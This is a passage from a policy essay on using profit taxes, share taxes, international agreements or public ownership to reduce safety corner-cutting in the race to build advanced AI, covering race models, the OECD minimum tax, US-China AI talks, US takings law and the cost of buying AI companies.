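A developer that left the country would need its researchers to follow, and nobody knows how many would. An American company can't avoid US tax simply by moving its headquarters abroad. If its old shareholders own at least 80% of the foreign company that replaces it, the United States generally keeps taxing it as American. But founders can start their next company in another country, and researchers can join it.

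Customers rarely move abroad, so a country could tax a share of each developer's worldwide profit equal to its share of the developer's sales. Developers would then save nothing by moving, and foreign developers would pay too. But one country's customers buy only part of a developer's output. If they bought 30% and the country taxed that share of the profit at 60%, it would take 18% of the developer's total profit. In the race model, that would raise the leader's safety only from 0.25 to 0.26 if the government wasted the money. Countries that together bought 90% of the output could raise it to 0.31 at the same tax rate.

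### The 15% minimum tax

Governments have already tried to stop companies playing them off against one another. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a 15% minimum tax for large multinationals, after negotiations run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD (2025) describes the original aim as "multilaterally agreed limitations on corporate tax competition".

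Suppose a company makes $10 billion in a country that taxes it at 5%. It pays $500 million there and, leaving aside some allowances, owes another $1 billion to reach the 15% minimum. The low-tax country can collect that $1 billion itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and failing that, other countries where the company operates can. A country therefore gains little by setting a lower rate than the rest.

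In January 2026 the countries in the agreement exempted American companies from both back-up rules. Their grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026), were that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. American companies are still subject to the minimum taxes that countries charge on profits made within their own borders, as BDO's *OECD Releases Guidance on Side-by-Side System* explains. President Trump had said that the global deal would have no force in the United States. The US Treasury welcomed the exemption for recognising American "tax sovereignty" over American companies' worldwide operations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD finalizes deal on global minimum tax with US carveout*.

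Tax campaigners were disappointed but had not lost hope. In *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, Milin and Georges prefer the weakened minimum tax to none.

This is a discouraging precedent for AI. Most of the leading developers are American, so the exemption covers the companies that an international AI tax would target. The rate is also much too low. In the race model, a 15% tax on the prize would raise safety from 0.25 to 0.26, and an ordinary profit tax with full deductions might do less. Even if every country charged the minimum, a developer facing a 60% tax at home could save 45 percentage points by moving its profits abroad. A US-led tax looks more feasible than one led by other governments, since the United States can tax its own companies' worldwide profits and has resisted letting other countries do so.

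### A tax on one side of the race

Suppose an American developer leads the race from the earlier example, with another American company 0.2 behind it and a Chinese developer 0.4 behind it. The payoffs are unchanged, so without a tax the second American company limits the leader's safety to 0.25.

An American tax makes the second company less eager, so the leader can take more precautions. It has no effect on the Chinese developer, which will try to overtake once the leader's safety rises above 0.5. If the government wastes the revenue, safety reaches 0.5 at a tax rate of about 83%, and a higher rate doesn't increase it further.

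Doubling the leader's safety would still be a large improvement, but only if the American companies stayed as far ahead as they were. The contest model showed that a tax can also reduce investment, which could shrink their lead. If the Chinese developer closed half the gap, the limit would fall to 0.25, the same as without the tax. If it narrowed the gap to 0.1, the limit would be 0.125, half the level without the tax.

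Some people warn that a country which slows down alone hands the lead to its rival. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. But a lead allows extra precautions only if the country that holds it is willing to slow down and give up some of it. The rival may also slow down when the leader does, if it has been learning from the leader's products and published research. It is hard to know from outside how much Chinese developers depend on these.

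A Chinese tax would help the leading American developer be careful. If China also taxed its developer at 83%, that developer would no longer limit the leader's precautions, and a still higher American tax could raise safety to 1. Each government would therefore benefit from the other's tax and could offer its own in exchange.

### A race between governments

A government may want AGI for military power, which a profit tax doesn't reduce. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model two states racing to build a dangerous new military technology, such as a powerful AI system. They keep most of Armstrong and colleagues' model, including enmity, but add luck. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety, and its chance of winning is

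1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is its performance minus its rival's. The number m is the race's decisiveness, or how reliably the state with the better performance wins. With a lead of 0.2, a state has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, a 73% chance if m is 5 and a 98% chance if m is 20. When m is infinite, the better performer always wins, and the leader's safety is again its lead in capability divided by enmity.

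Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead, rather than luck, determines the winner. States then gain more by cutting corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness rose during the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on all sides were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans knew enough to forecast when they would have a bomb, and spending on it reached 0.4% of the country's GDP in 1944. If AI follows the same course, states will be most tempted to cut corners when AGI looks close.

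Knowing more about a rival's progress can make a race safer or more dangerous. A state that finds it is far behind may give up, while two states that find they are level will both cut precautions. In the main example, open information is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Secrecy misled the United States in the missile race of the 1950s. It believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and built missiles as fast as it could, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues use these cases to illustrate the model, not to test it.

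The race is also more dangerous if the loser's technology can cause a disaster too, because each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. And it is more dangerous if the states care less about avoiding disasters. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies do care less, and that a democracy racing against one would become less careful in response. They base this on evidence about military casualties. The difference may be smaller in a technology race, since both the American and Soviet nuclear programmes took serious risks with other people's safety.

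Nationalisation could therefore replace a race between companies with a worse one between governments. Suppose the American government merged the two American developers in the example. With no domestic rival, the merged project could raise its safety from 0.25 to 0.5. But the takeover might convince China that it was in a military contest. If China regarded an American victory as no better than a disaster, the limit would fall to 0.4. If China also sped up and halved the gap, the limit would fall to 0.2, which is below the 0.25 the two companies had when racing each other.

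### Could governments inspect one another's projects?

One argument for nationalisation is that a government running its country's only AI project could at least negotiate with other countries about it. It could promise to slow down without first persuading or compelling several companies, and foreign inspectors would have fewer places to visit.

American officials made a related argument about atomic energy in 1946. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal doubted that inspectors could police nationally owned plants, because the same plant could make fuel for power stations or for bombs. It proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and all the dangerous plants. Finding a nationally owned plant of this kind would then be enough to show that the country was cheating, whatever the plant was for. That June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a version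 of the plan to the United Nations, adding punishments for violators that no country could veto.

The Soviet Union objected to the order of steps in the American plan, which let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working but required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own programme first. The Soviet government wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs before agreeing on controls. It also refused to give up its veto in an organisation where the United States had most of the votes. In December 1946, five days after Soviet scientists started up their first reactor, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never put into effect.

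A country that leads in AI would face the same difficulty if it asked a rival to stop and accept inspectors while keeping its own best models. It would have to give something up at the start, perhaps by pausing first or letting the rival's inspectors into its own data centres.

State projects are not always easier to inspect than companies. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme, partly in closed cities that Emery-Xu and colleagues say were missing from most maps. When anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in 1979 and killed dozens of people, the government blamed bad meat. South Africa refused international inspections of some of its nuclear facilities and secretly built six nuclear weapons. Companies leak information, their employees can resign and talk, and they sometimes let in outside evaluators such as METR,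 whereas a government can classify the whole project. One state project would be easier to inspect than five companies if the government wanted inspectors there, but probably harder otherwise.

### What an agreement would need

An agreement would have to settle at least five matters, and the answers differ for a tax and for public ownership:

| Question | Agreement on a tax | Agreement on public ownership |
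|---|---|---|
| What is the common rule? | A minimum rate on the winner's profit, with limits on deductions and subsidies | A minimum public share, with votes attached |
| Who is covered? | Companies above a profit threshold | Projects above a threshold of computing power, including military ones |
| How do members check? | Company accounts and tax returns | Chip counts, electricity use and visits to data centres |
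| What happens to a member that leaves? | Other members tax its developers' sales | It loses access to chips, or its share of other projects |
| Who gets the money? | A formula agreed in advance | A formula agreed in advance |

A tax rate agreed between countries would be easy to undermine. A government could charge its developer 60% on $100 billion of profit and hand the $60 billion back as cheap electricity and computing power. The developer would appear to pay the full tax but would have as much reason to race as before. The agreement would therefore need to limit subsidies as well as set a tax rate, and governments could easily hide subsidies in military contracts.

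Companies could also exploit the definition of a developer. Faivre and Cen ask whether it should include a company that adapts somebody else's model, and note that companies can relabel their systems or change them slightly to fall outside a definition. Governments would have reasons to help their own companies do this.

The penalty has to work before the race ends. A fine due in five years won't deter a state that expects to have a superintelligence in one year. Cutting off chips would take effect sooner, but the United States has already carried out much of that threat against China. Bessent said that the most advanced American chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200. He also said China was ordering few of them while it tried to develop its own chips, and that he thought it was probably many years behind. For now, Washington might get more from offering better chips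 to a country that joined than from threatening to withhold them, though the offer will be worth less as Chinese chips improve.

### Why the division of the proceeds matters

Suppose two state projects are racing, the leader is 0.4 ahead and each government considers its rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The leader's safety is 0.4. If the winner had to destroy 30% of its gains, safety would still be 0.4, because everything at stake would shrink in proportion. If the winner gave that 30% to the loser instead, safety would rise to 0.7, and at a share of 37.5% the leader could choose complete safety. A state that expects to share in its rival's success has less to gain by overtaking and more to lose from a disaster.

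A purely national tax does not reduce a foreign government's incentive to cut safety corners. The Sanders bill, for example, would pay its dividends to Americans, so China would gain nothing if the United States won the AI race. To change that, part of the revenue would have to go abroad, which would be hard to explain to the voters who had been promised it.

Power is harder to divide than money. If half of the prize were power and the two states split only the money equally, safety would rise only to 0.6. The agreement would also need to cover power, for instance by giving each state a veto over military uses.

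As with a tax on companies, the promise works only if the loser believes the winner will keep it, so the loser needs to hold something of value before the race ends. This could be shares, board seats or data centres on its own territory. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest a version that requires less trust, in which leading states share technology with states that are clearly behind, or pay them, to keep them from racing. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, many countries have accepted help with peaceful nuclear technology and forgone nuclear weapons.

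### CERN and Intelsat

Two organisations show how states can share a technology. CERN, the European physics laboratory, was founded in 1954. Its member states contribute roughly in proportion to their national income, have one vote each on its council and publish its results. Intelsat, founded in 1964, built a worldwide network of communications satellites. Its members were shareholders who earned a return, and their votes depended largely on how much they invested in the system and used it. To protect smaller members, it also had a chamber where each country had one vote.

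CERN and Intelsat did not stop other countries from building their own particle accelerators and satellite networks. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building accelerators, and the Soviet Union set up the Intersputnik satellite network with other socialist countries. Bostrom (2025) makes this point in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* and argues that a joint AI project would end the race only if its members also agreed to close their own AI projects.

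He sees other problems with a CERN for AGI. It would need enormous public funding, take a long time to set up and might be too slow to compete. It would also employ people from many countries, which is harmless in particle physics but would make it hard to stop someone stealing a dangerous model. However, great powers might accept it more readily than an American project. Intelsat is closer to what he wants, because its members invested money in it and had votes in proportion to their investment.

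### Foreign shareholders instead of expropriation

Bostrom would leave AGI to one or more companies and encourage people and governments worldwide to buy their shares. Anyone might be able to buy ordinary shares, while shares with extra votes could be reserved for citizens of countries that accepted common rules on responsible AI. Rival powers could invest too, perhaps with a limit such as 20% per country. The host government would still regulate safety and could stop a dangerous model, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares.

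The promise matters because foreigners won't rely on shares that Washington might seize. Bostrom suggests backing it with laws and treaties, and with data centres abroad that other countries could seize if the United States broke its promise. He also describes data centres that would run only while enough countries kept sending coded approvals. These protections have a drawback for safety, because if the American government can't seize a data centre, it may also be unable to shut it down in an emergency without the host country's cooperation.

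He expects foreign shareholding to reduce the urgency of rival projects only "at the margins", and the race model gives a similar result. In the example with two states, a 20% stake in the leading project would raise safety from 0.4 to 0.5, or to 0.44 if half of the prize were power that shareholders would not receive. Foreign shareholding would help more if shareholders had a real say in military uses, but that is what the host country would be least willing to give them.

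Bostrom also thinks open investment would be fairer than nationalisation. An American state project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the US. He estimates a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality from 0 to 1) of about 0.96 for such a project and 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and poor countries would own very little under either.

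Bostrom's plan conflicts with a heavy national tax. If the United States took half of the developers' profits and spent the money at home, a foreign government's 20% stake would be worth half as much, and that government would have less reason to hold back. The Sanders bill would halve the value of existing foreign shareholdings without compensation. A tax could avoid this if countries, including rivals, shared the revenue by a formula. Bostrom notes that tax normally goes to the country where a company is incorporated, which might lead other countries to prefer an international consortium like Intelsat.

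The main choices for international ownership compare as follows:

| Model | Owners | Who receives the gains | Rival projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | An international authority | Participating countries | The plan would have banned them |
| CERN | Member states | Anyone who can use the published results | They continued |
| Intelsat | Member states, by investment and use | The same members | They continued |
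| Open global investment | Shareholders around the world | Shareholders, after the host country's taxes | They would continue, perhaps with less urgency |

Of these proposals, only the Baruch Plan would have ended the race, and it is also the only one that countries with the technology rejected. Bostrom's model requires the least from governments and is closest to present arrangements, especially since Anthropic's shares went on public sale in November 2026. It is also the least effective against a government that wants AGI for power.

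### When to start negotiating

Naudé and Dimitri thought that international coordination was not yet urgent, because so few countries were working on advanced AI. They have a point if one country is far enough ahead. If the Chinese developer in the earlier example were 0.8 behind instead of 0.4, it would not limit the American leader's precautions, and a national tax could be enough.

But two countries are enough for a race, and how close they are matters more than how many others are taking part. Having few countries in the race is also a reason to negotiate early, since two governments can agree more easily than twenty. The minimum tax took years to negotiate, many countries began charging it only in 2024, and by 2026 the United States had obtained its exemption. If governments waited until a second country was about to build AGI, they would be negotiating when, according to Emery-Xu and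 colleagues, the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former officials thought the talks would give Washington a useful view of China's progress and weaknesses. In the state-race model, such knowledge helps calm a race if it reveals that one side is far ahead, but may do harm if it reveals that the two are nearly level.

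*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries held their first AI dialogue of the year in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026). It is unclear whether the November round took place.

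Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

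Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Bessent insisted that the pledge had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. The pledge limits how they use AI in war, but not how fast they develop it.

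An incident channel could be a small first step towards verification if the two governments used it honestly. But nothing they announced in September or November covers a common tax, joint ownership or the pace of development. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the unresolved issues include tariff cuts and the future of their tariff truce.

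## Could a government lawfully and practically carry it out?

In the United States, Congress can tax AI profits at very high rates and can nationalise an AI company if it pays the owners. It is much less clear that Congress can take half of a company's shares without paying for them, as Senator Sanders proposes. Paying for the shares would remove most of the legal risk, but it would give shareholders the payoff that the policy is meant to reduce.

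### Taxing profits and paper gains

The Constitution gives Congress broad power to tax but requires it to divide any "direct tax" among the states by population. Glogower (2024), in *The Constitutional Limits to the Taxing Power*, calls this impracticable or impossible today. Mississippi, for example, has about 0.9% of the population and hardly any AI companies, but it would have to provide about $60 billion of a $7 trillion tax on them. The Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes from this rule, so a profit tax or windfall tax is on firm legal ground. The wartime taxes of up to 95% suggest that courts would accept a high rate.

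Naudé and Dimitri's tax, which rises with the danger of the AI system, is a little more open to legal challenge. In 1922 the Supreme Court struck down a 10% tax on the profits of companies that employed children, because it saw the tax as a penalty in disguise. Congress now has much more power to regulate business directly, so a court might uphold Naudé and Dimitri's tax even if it considered it a penalty.

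Most of what AI founders and investors have gained so far is a rise in the price of shares they haven't sold. A tax on these unrealised gains would reach them while the race was still going on, but it might be unconstitutional. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court voted seven to two to uphold a one-off tax on Americans who owned shares in foreign companies with undistributed profits (TaxProf Blog, *7-2 Supreme Court Upholds Mandatory Repatriation Tax In Moore*, 2024). Because those companies had already received the profits, the justices did not decide whether Congress can tax a gain that nobody has received (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Declines to Decide Whether Sixteenth Amendment Requires "Realization" to Tax Income*, 2024), but four of the nine indicated that it can't.

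### A tax or a taking?

The Sanders bill taxes companies instead of their shareholders, and describes its tax as an excise, a tax on an activity. Congress doesn't have to divide excises among the states by population. But the company would pay with a half stake in itself, and the Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property without just compensation.

Ilya Somin, a law professor, argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that Sanders' plan is plainly a taking. He writes that taking half of someone's house is still a taking, and that if the government could avoid this by calling it a tax, it could take almost anything. He also points out that Sanders openly wants control of the companies, which an ordinary tax doesn't give.

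The main legal defence is *Sharing the Algorithm*, the article by law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz on which Sanders based his bill. They argue that issuing new shares dilutes the old ones without confiscating them. They are not neutral, since Polcz helped draft the bill, according to UC Davis School of Law's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill Based on Professor Polcz's Research*. But they expect lawsuits and say where they think the case is weakest. One line of legal reasoning treats a demand for money, or something equivalent to it, as a tax, and a demand for a specific asset as a taking. No court has decided which category a demand for listed shares falls into.

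In 1929 the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. This is the best precedent for a tax paid in goods in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, by Bearer-Friend and Polcz. The court considered the shells "ordinary articles of commerce", and Bearer-Friend and Polcz think shares fit the same description. But taking half of a company's shares would also give the government half of the votes, whereas collecting shells gave Maryland no say in the oyster business.

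Glogower gives three signs that a demand is a taking: it singles out one owner, it concerns a particular piece of property, or the proceeds go to a particular purpose. The Sanders bill lacks the first sign, because it covers every AI company above a revenue threshold. It has the second, since a company can pay only in its own new shares. Whether it has the third is less clear, because the money would go into a special fund but Congress could spend it on almost anything from housing to cash payments.

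Congress could improve its chances by taking a smaller stake, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz did not have a controlling one in mind. It could also let companies pay in cash, although few could afford to, and the public would then get no shareholder votes. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect their tax to slow AI down by discouraging investors and giving the public a voice that might delay some projects. They treat this as an acceptable drawback rather than a reason for the tax.

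### The government's shares in AIG

In September 2008 the insurer AIG was close to bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend it $85 billion and demanded 79.9% of its equity. AIG's board accepted, with one director voting against. Starr International, a large shareholder controlled by AIG's former chief executive, later sued the government on behalf of itself and other shareholders for more than $20 billion.

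The trial judge ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to demand AIG's shares in return for its loan, but awarded Starr nothing. The judge reasoned that compensation depends on what the owner lost, not on what the government gained, and that AIG's shares would have been worthless without the loan. A *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, *Starr International Co. v. United States*, doubted that this reasoning would last. A week after the ruling, the Supreme Court decided in a case about raisins that when the government takes property, it normally owes the owner the market value at that time.

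An appeals court then threw out the finding of illegality without deciding whether it was right. The Federal Circuit held in *Starr International Company v. US* (2017) that the claim belonged to AIG, not its shareholders. Issuing new shares reduces the value of every existing share equally, so the law treats the harm as the company's. The judges saw a "material difference" between issuing new shares and taking existing ones. Law & Liberty's *From Kelo to Starr* objected that, under this ruling, the government could unlawfully deprive shareholders of ownership and control as long as it didn't seize their shares. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018.

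The Sanders bill accepts payment only in new shares, so shareholders who sued would have the same difficulty. The company itself could still sue, which AIG's board chose not to do. But a company generally has to pay a federal tax before challenging it in court. Unless a court made an exception for such an unusual tax, the government's commission could hold half the board seats by the time the company could sue, and could vote against suing.

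The AIG case is a poor guide to whether the tax itself is lawful, because the appeals court did not decide that question and AIG received a loan that saved it. A financially healthy AI developer that got nothing in return for its shares would have a much stronger claim. If it won, the government might have to return the shares or pay their full market value.

### What a president could do alone

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Eight weeks later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do so, because no law allowed it. Congress had considered giving presidents this power in 1947 and decided against it. A president who seized OpenAI by decree would face the same objection, even in a real emergency.

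Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to increase production for defence. It lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers', direct scarce materials and collect information from companies. President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report their largest training runs, a requirement that President Trump withdrew in 2025. The Act once let the government requisition property for a fair price, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. A president might interpret the Act broadly to ration developers' chips, but nothing in it clearly allows an order to stop training.

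A president can also bargain for shares, as Trump did with Intel. Somin thinks this is open to legal objections too, but less obviously unconstitutional than confiscation. The government would get only what a company was willing to give up. Intel agreed to a stake of about 10%, and OpenAI has suggested 5%.

Congress could give the government control without ownership. Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor, considers regulation the main advantage of a public stake. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (2026), he suggests a golden share or treating AI companies as public utilities. American governments have long regulated railways and power companies as utilities, including the prices they charge. Regulating AI companies this way would cost far less than buying them and fits established law better than a share tax. It might still lead to lawsuits, because companies can argue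 that a rule forcing them to reveal trade secrets takes their property. According to Lawfare, the law on this is uncertain and AI companies are particularly likely to make the argument.

### Foreign shareholders

Foreign owners may have another way to claim compensation. The United States has agreements with several dozen countries that forbid it to expropriate their investors without promptly paying market value. Ordinary taxes don't usually count as expropriation, but a tribunal can decide that a particular tax does. In 2014 one ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to shareholders in the oil company Yukos, because it found that Russia had used tax demands to bankrupt the company and take its assets. Tribunals also often let shareholders claim for the fall in value of their own shares, which Starr could not do.

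Treaty protection for foreign investors varies by country. Investors from Singapore can take the United States to arbitration under a trade agreement. A 1953 treaty entitles Japanese companies such as SoftBank, an investor in OpenAI, to just compensation, but the Japanese government would have to bring the case. China has no comparable treaty with the United States.

### The price of buying the companies

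By 4 December 2026 Anthropic's shares were about 45% above their offer price of $83, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026), implying that the company was worth about $2.2 trillion. Estimates for the whole industry vary with what they include. In June, Bernie Sanders's Senate office valued a half stake in the companies covered by the bill at $7 trillion. An opinion article opposing the bill, the Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab*, valued a half stake in the top seven AI companies at about $2.5 trillion. For comparison, the federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in revenue in the 2025 fiscal year.

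| Purchase at market value | Cost | Equivalent in federal revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Half of Anthropic | $1.1 trillion | 2½ months |
| All of Anthropic | $2.2 trillion | 5 months |
| Half of the top seven AI companies | $2.5 trillion | 6 months |
| Half of every company the bill covers | $7 trillion | 16 months |

The government could borrow the money and would own something valuable in return. At a rate of 4.5%, interest on the purchase of Anthropic would cost about $100 billion a year until the company paid dividends or the government sold its shares. For comparison, Congress authorised $700 billion for the entire 2008 bank rescue.

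Full compensation also works against the aim of slowing the race. Anthropic's share price includes investors' hopes that it will win. If those hopes account for $1 trillion of the company's value, the government would pay shareholders $1 trillion for a victory it might want to delay or prevent. A developer that expected such a purchase would still want to make itself as valuable as possible beforehand, so the incentive to race would remain until the takeover. The Sanders bill, by contrast, would halve what existing shareholders could expect to gain, and developers would know this while they were still racing.

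A government might try to lower the price by passing a windfall tax first and buying the shares after they fell. But when courts value property, they generally ignore a fall in price caused by the plan to take it. Owners would argue that the tax was the first step of the takeover.

Waiting for a crash would be cheaper. The US government got its AIG shares for $500,000 and the promise of the loan, and later sold them for a gain of at least $17.6 billion. When Britain nationalised the failing bank Northern Rock in 2008, its shareholders got nothing, because the law required the valuer to assume that the bank had no government support. If Anthropic's shares fell by 80%, the company would cost about $430 billion, or one month of federal revenue. But a government can't choose when a crash happens. Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week of going on sale, but were well above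 it by early December. The takeover would also come after the race had weakened, as it would under Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders's plan.

### Keeping the staff

AI developers pay their staff partly in shares. Under the Sanders bill, an engineer with $4 million in shares would be left with about $2 million. The company could give the engineer another $2 million in shares to make up for the loss, but would then have to give the public fund the same amount, a rule that Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) highlights. According to the text published by the U.S. Senate, the rule would also apply to shares that a company had promised its staff before the bill became law but had not yet delivered.

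California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, bans most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, most likely for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. A tax on every large American developer would give staff fewer places to go for better pay, though they could still start a company too small for the tax to cover.

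Faivre and Cen note that governments already struggle to compete with private companies for AI experts. The bill would cap the pay of the commission's own staff at about $185,000 a year, far less than many of the people they oversaw would earn. Congress can make exceptions. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, sets its own salaries and has paid its chief executive around $10 million in some years. If the government bought Anthropic, it could pay 2,000 researchers $5 million each for $10 billion a year, less than 0.5% of the purchase price, but defending those salaries to voters would be harder than funding them.

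Some people would leave however much they were paid, because they distrusted the government or disliked working in secret. Their departure might slow the race, but a developer could lose its best safety researchers as easily as other staff.

An ordinary agency would also find it hard to do fast-changing research. It depends on Congress for its budget, and a dispute over spending shut down much of the federal government for 43 days in autumn 2025. A company that loses a bid for a large federal contract can protest to Congress's audit office, which has up to 100 days to decide. Such delays would hold up safety testing as well as the training of new models. A government-owned corporation, or a laboratory run by a contractor, could avoid many of them.

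### Drawing a line around AI

A state that takes over AI has to decide which businesses count as AI businesses. The Sanders bill covers so much of the technology industry that Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell would have to pay, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*. Bearer-Friend and Polcz found no agreed definition of AI among legal scholars. They would let the Treasury write one and revise it as companies found ways round it. They would also make large buyers of AI report their purchases, so that a company couldn't tell its customers that it sold AI and tell the tax authority that it didn't. The Sanders bill includes such a reporting rule.

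Separating AI from the rest of a large company is especially hard. Google uses its models in its search engine, so even if it moved them to a new company, the search business would still need them. Suppose the new company did work worth $10 billion for Google's search business but charged only $1 billion. The other $9 billion would stay with Google's private shareholders. Bearer-Friend and Polcz warn that firms could shift value this way more easily if the government took shares in a separate AI company rather than in the whole firm. But a stake in the whole of Google would make the government part-owner of businesses that have nothing to do with the AI race.

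The bill allows 90 days for separation. AT&T took two years to split off its local telephone companies after agreeing to do so in January 1982. Google's engineers, data centres and contracts may be just as hard to divide.

### How quickly a government could act

Governments have sometimes moved very fast, usually when a company was failing or Congress had already agreed on what to do. Courts have taken much longer:

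| Action | Period | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| AIG rescue | From AIG's first urgent warning to its board's acceptance, September 2008 | 4 days |
| US tax cuts of 2017 | From the bill's introduction to the president's signature | 7 weeks |
| Federal takeover of US airport screening | From the law to federal screeners at nearly every airport, 2001–02 | 1 year |
| Nationalisation of British coal | From Labour's election victory to the takeover, 1945–47 | 17 months |
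| *Moore v. United States* | From the tax to the ruling, 2017–24 | 6½ years |
| AIG lawsuit | From the government's demand for shares to the appeal ruling, 2008–17 | More than 8 years |

OpenAI published its first GPT model after Congress passed the tax at issue in *Moore*, and had released GPT-4o by the time of the ruling. Progress has since sped up. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A court could therefore still be considering an AI share tax when the race ended. Until it ruled, developers would not know whether the tax would survive, and those that expected to win in court would have less reason to slow down.

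A tax bill can be easier to pass than most other AI laws. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can use budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. They add that companies and tax officials already know how to administer taxes, so a new tax can start working sooner than a new regulator. A president who disliked the tax could still veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

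Reconciliation also limits what a bill can contain. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose, and keeping it then takes 60 votes. A windfall tax would probably pass this test, but the Sanders bill's rules on board seats and splitting up companies, the parts that would give the public a say over the pace of AI, probably would not. Even the transfer of shares might be hard to include, because the budget office would have to estimate the revenue from shares that the fund was supposed to keep.

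The government could take over a developer faster in an emergency if Congress had already passed a law saying when it could do so and how it would pay. Congress did something similar in 1916, when it authorised the president to take control of the railways in wartime. President Wilson used that power in December 1917, and three months later Congress settled how to compensate the owners.

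## Should a government own a superintelligent system?

Even if a government could lawfully take over its AI developers and keep their staff, it might be the wrong owner. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, which is a good reason to want public control of a technology that could kill people who never agreed to the risk. But a government already commands the army and the police, and ownership would give it the most capable AI as well.

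### A danger to everyone, built on common knowledge

Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that public shareholding is mainly a question about democracy. They ask whether the public will have a meaningful say while a handful of companies remake work and public debate. They see democratic benefits in public stakes but criticise the Trump administration for demanding a tenth of Intel with little or no public discussion. The administration has since announced deals for shares in more than two dozen companies.

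The argument is stronger for superintelligence than for computer chips. If a developer loses control of its system, the victims will include people who never bought its products or its shares. Democracies usually require anyone who creates a serious danger, such as a nuclear power station, to get permission from officials who answer to voters. The journalist Spencer Ackerman calls this "a sovereignty question" in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). He objects to a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, under which regulators would block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The threshold doesn't make smaller harms legal, but Ackerman has a point that a company shouldn't help decide how much danger it may create.

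He also notes that outsiders can't see into the laboratories, so they can't tell whether warnings of extinction are sincere or meant to impress investors. An owner could find out. If the warnings are sincere, it is hard to see why property rights should settle the matter. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues similarly that executives who predict AI will ruin livelihoods can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. Sam Altman has said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, though he doesn't expect it to happen soon.

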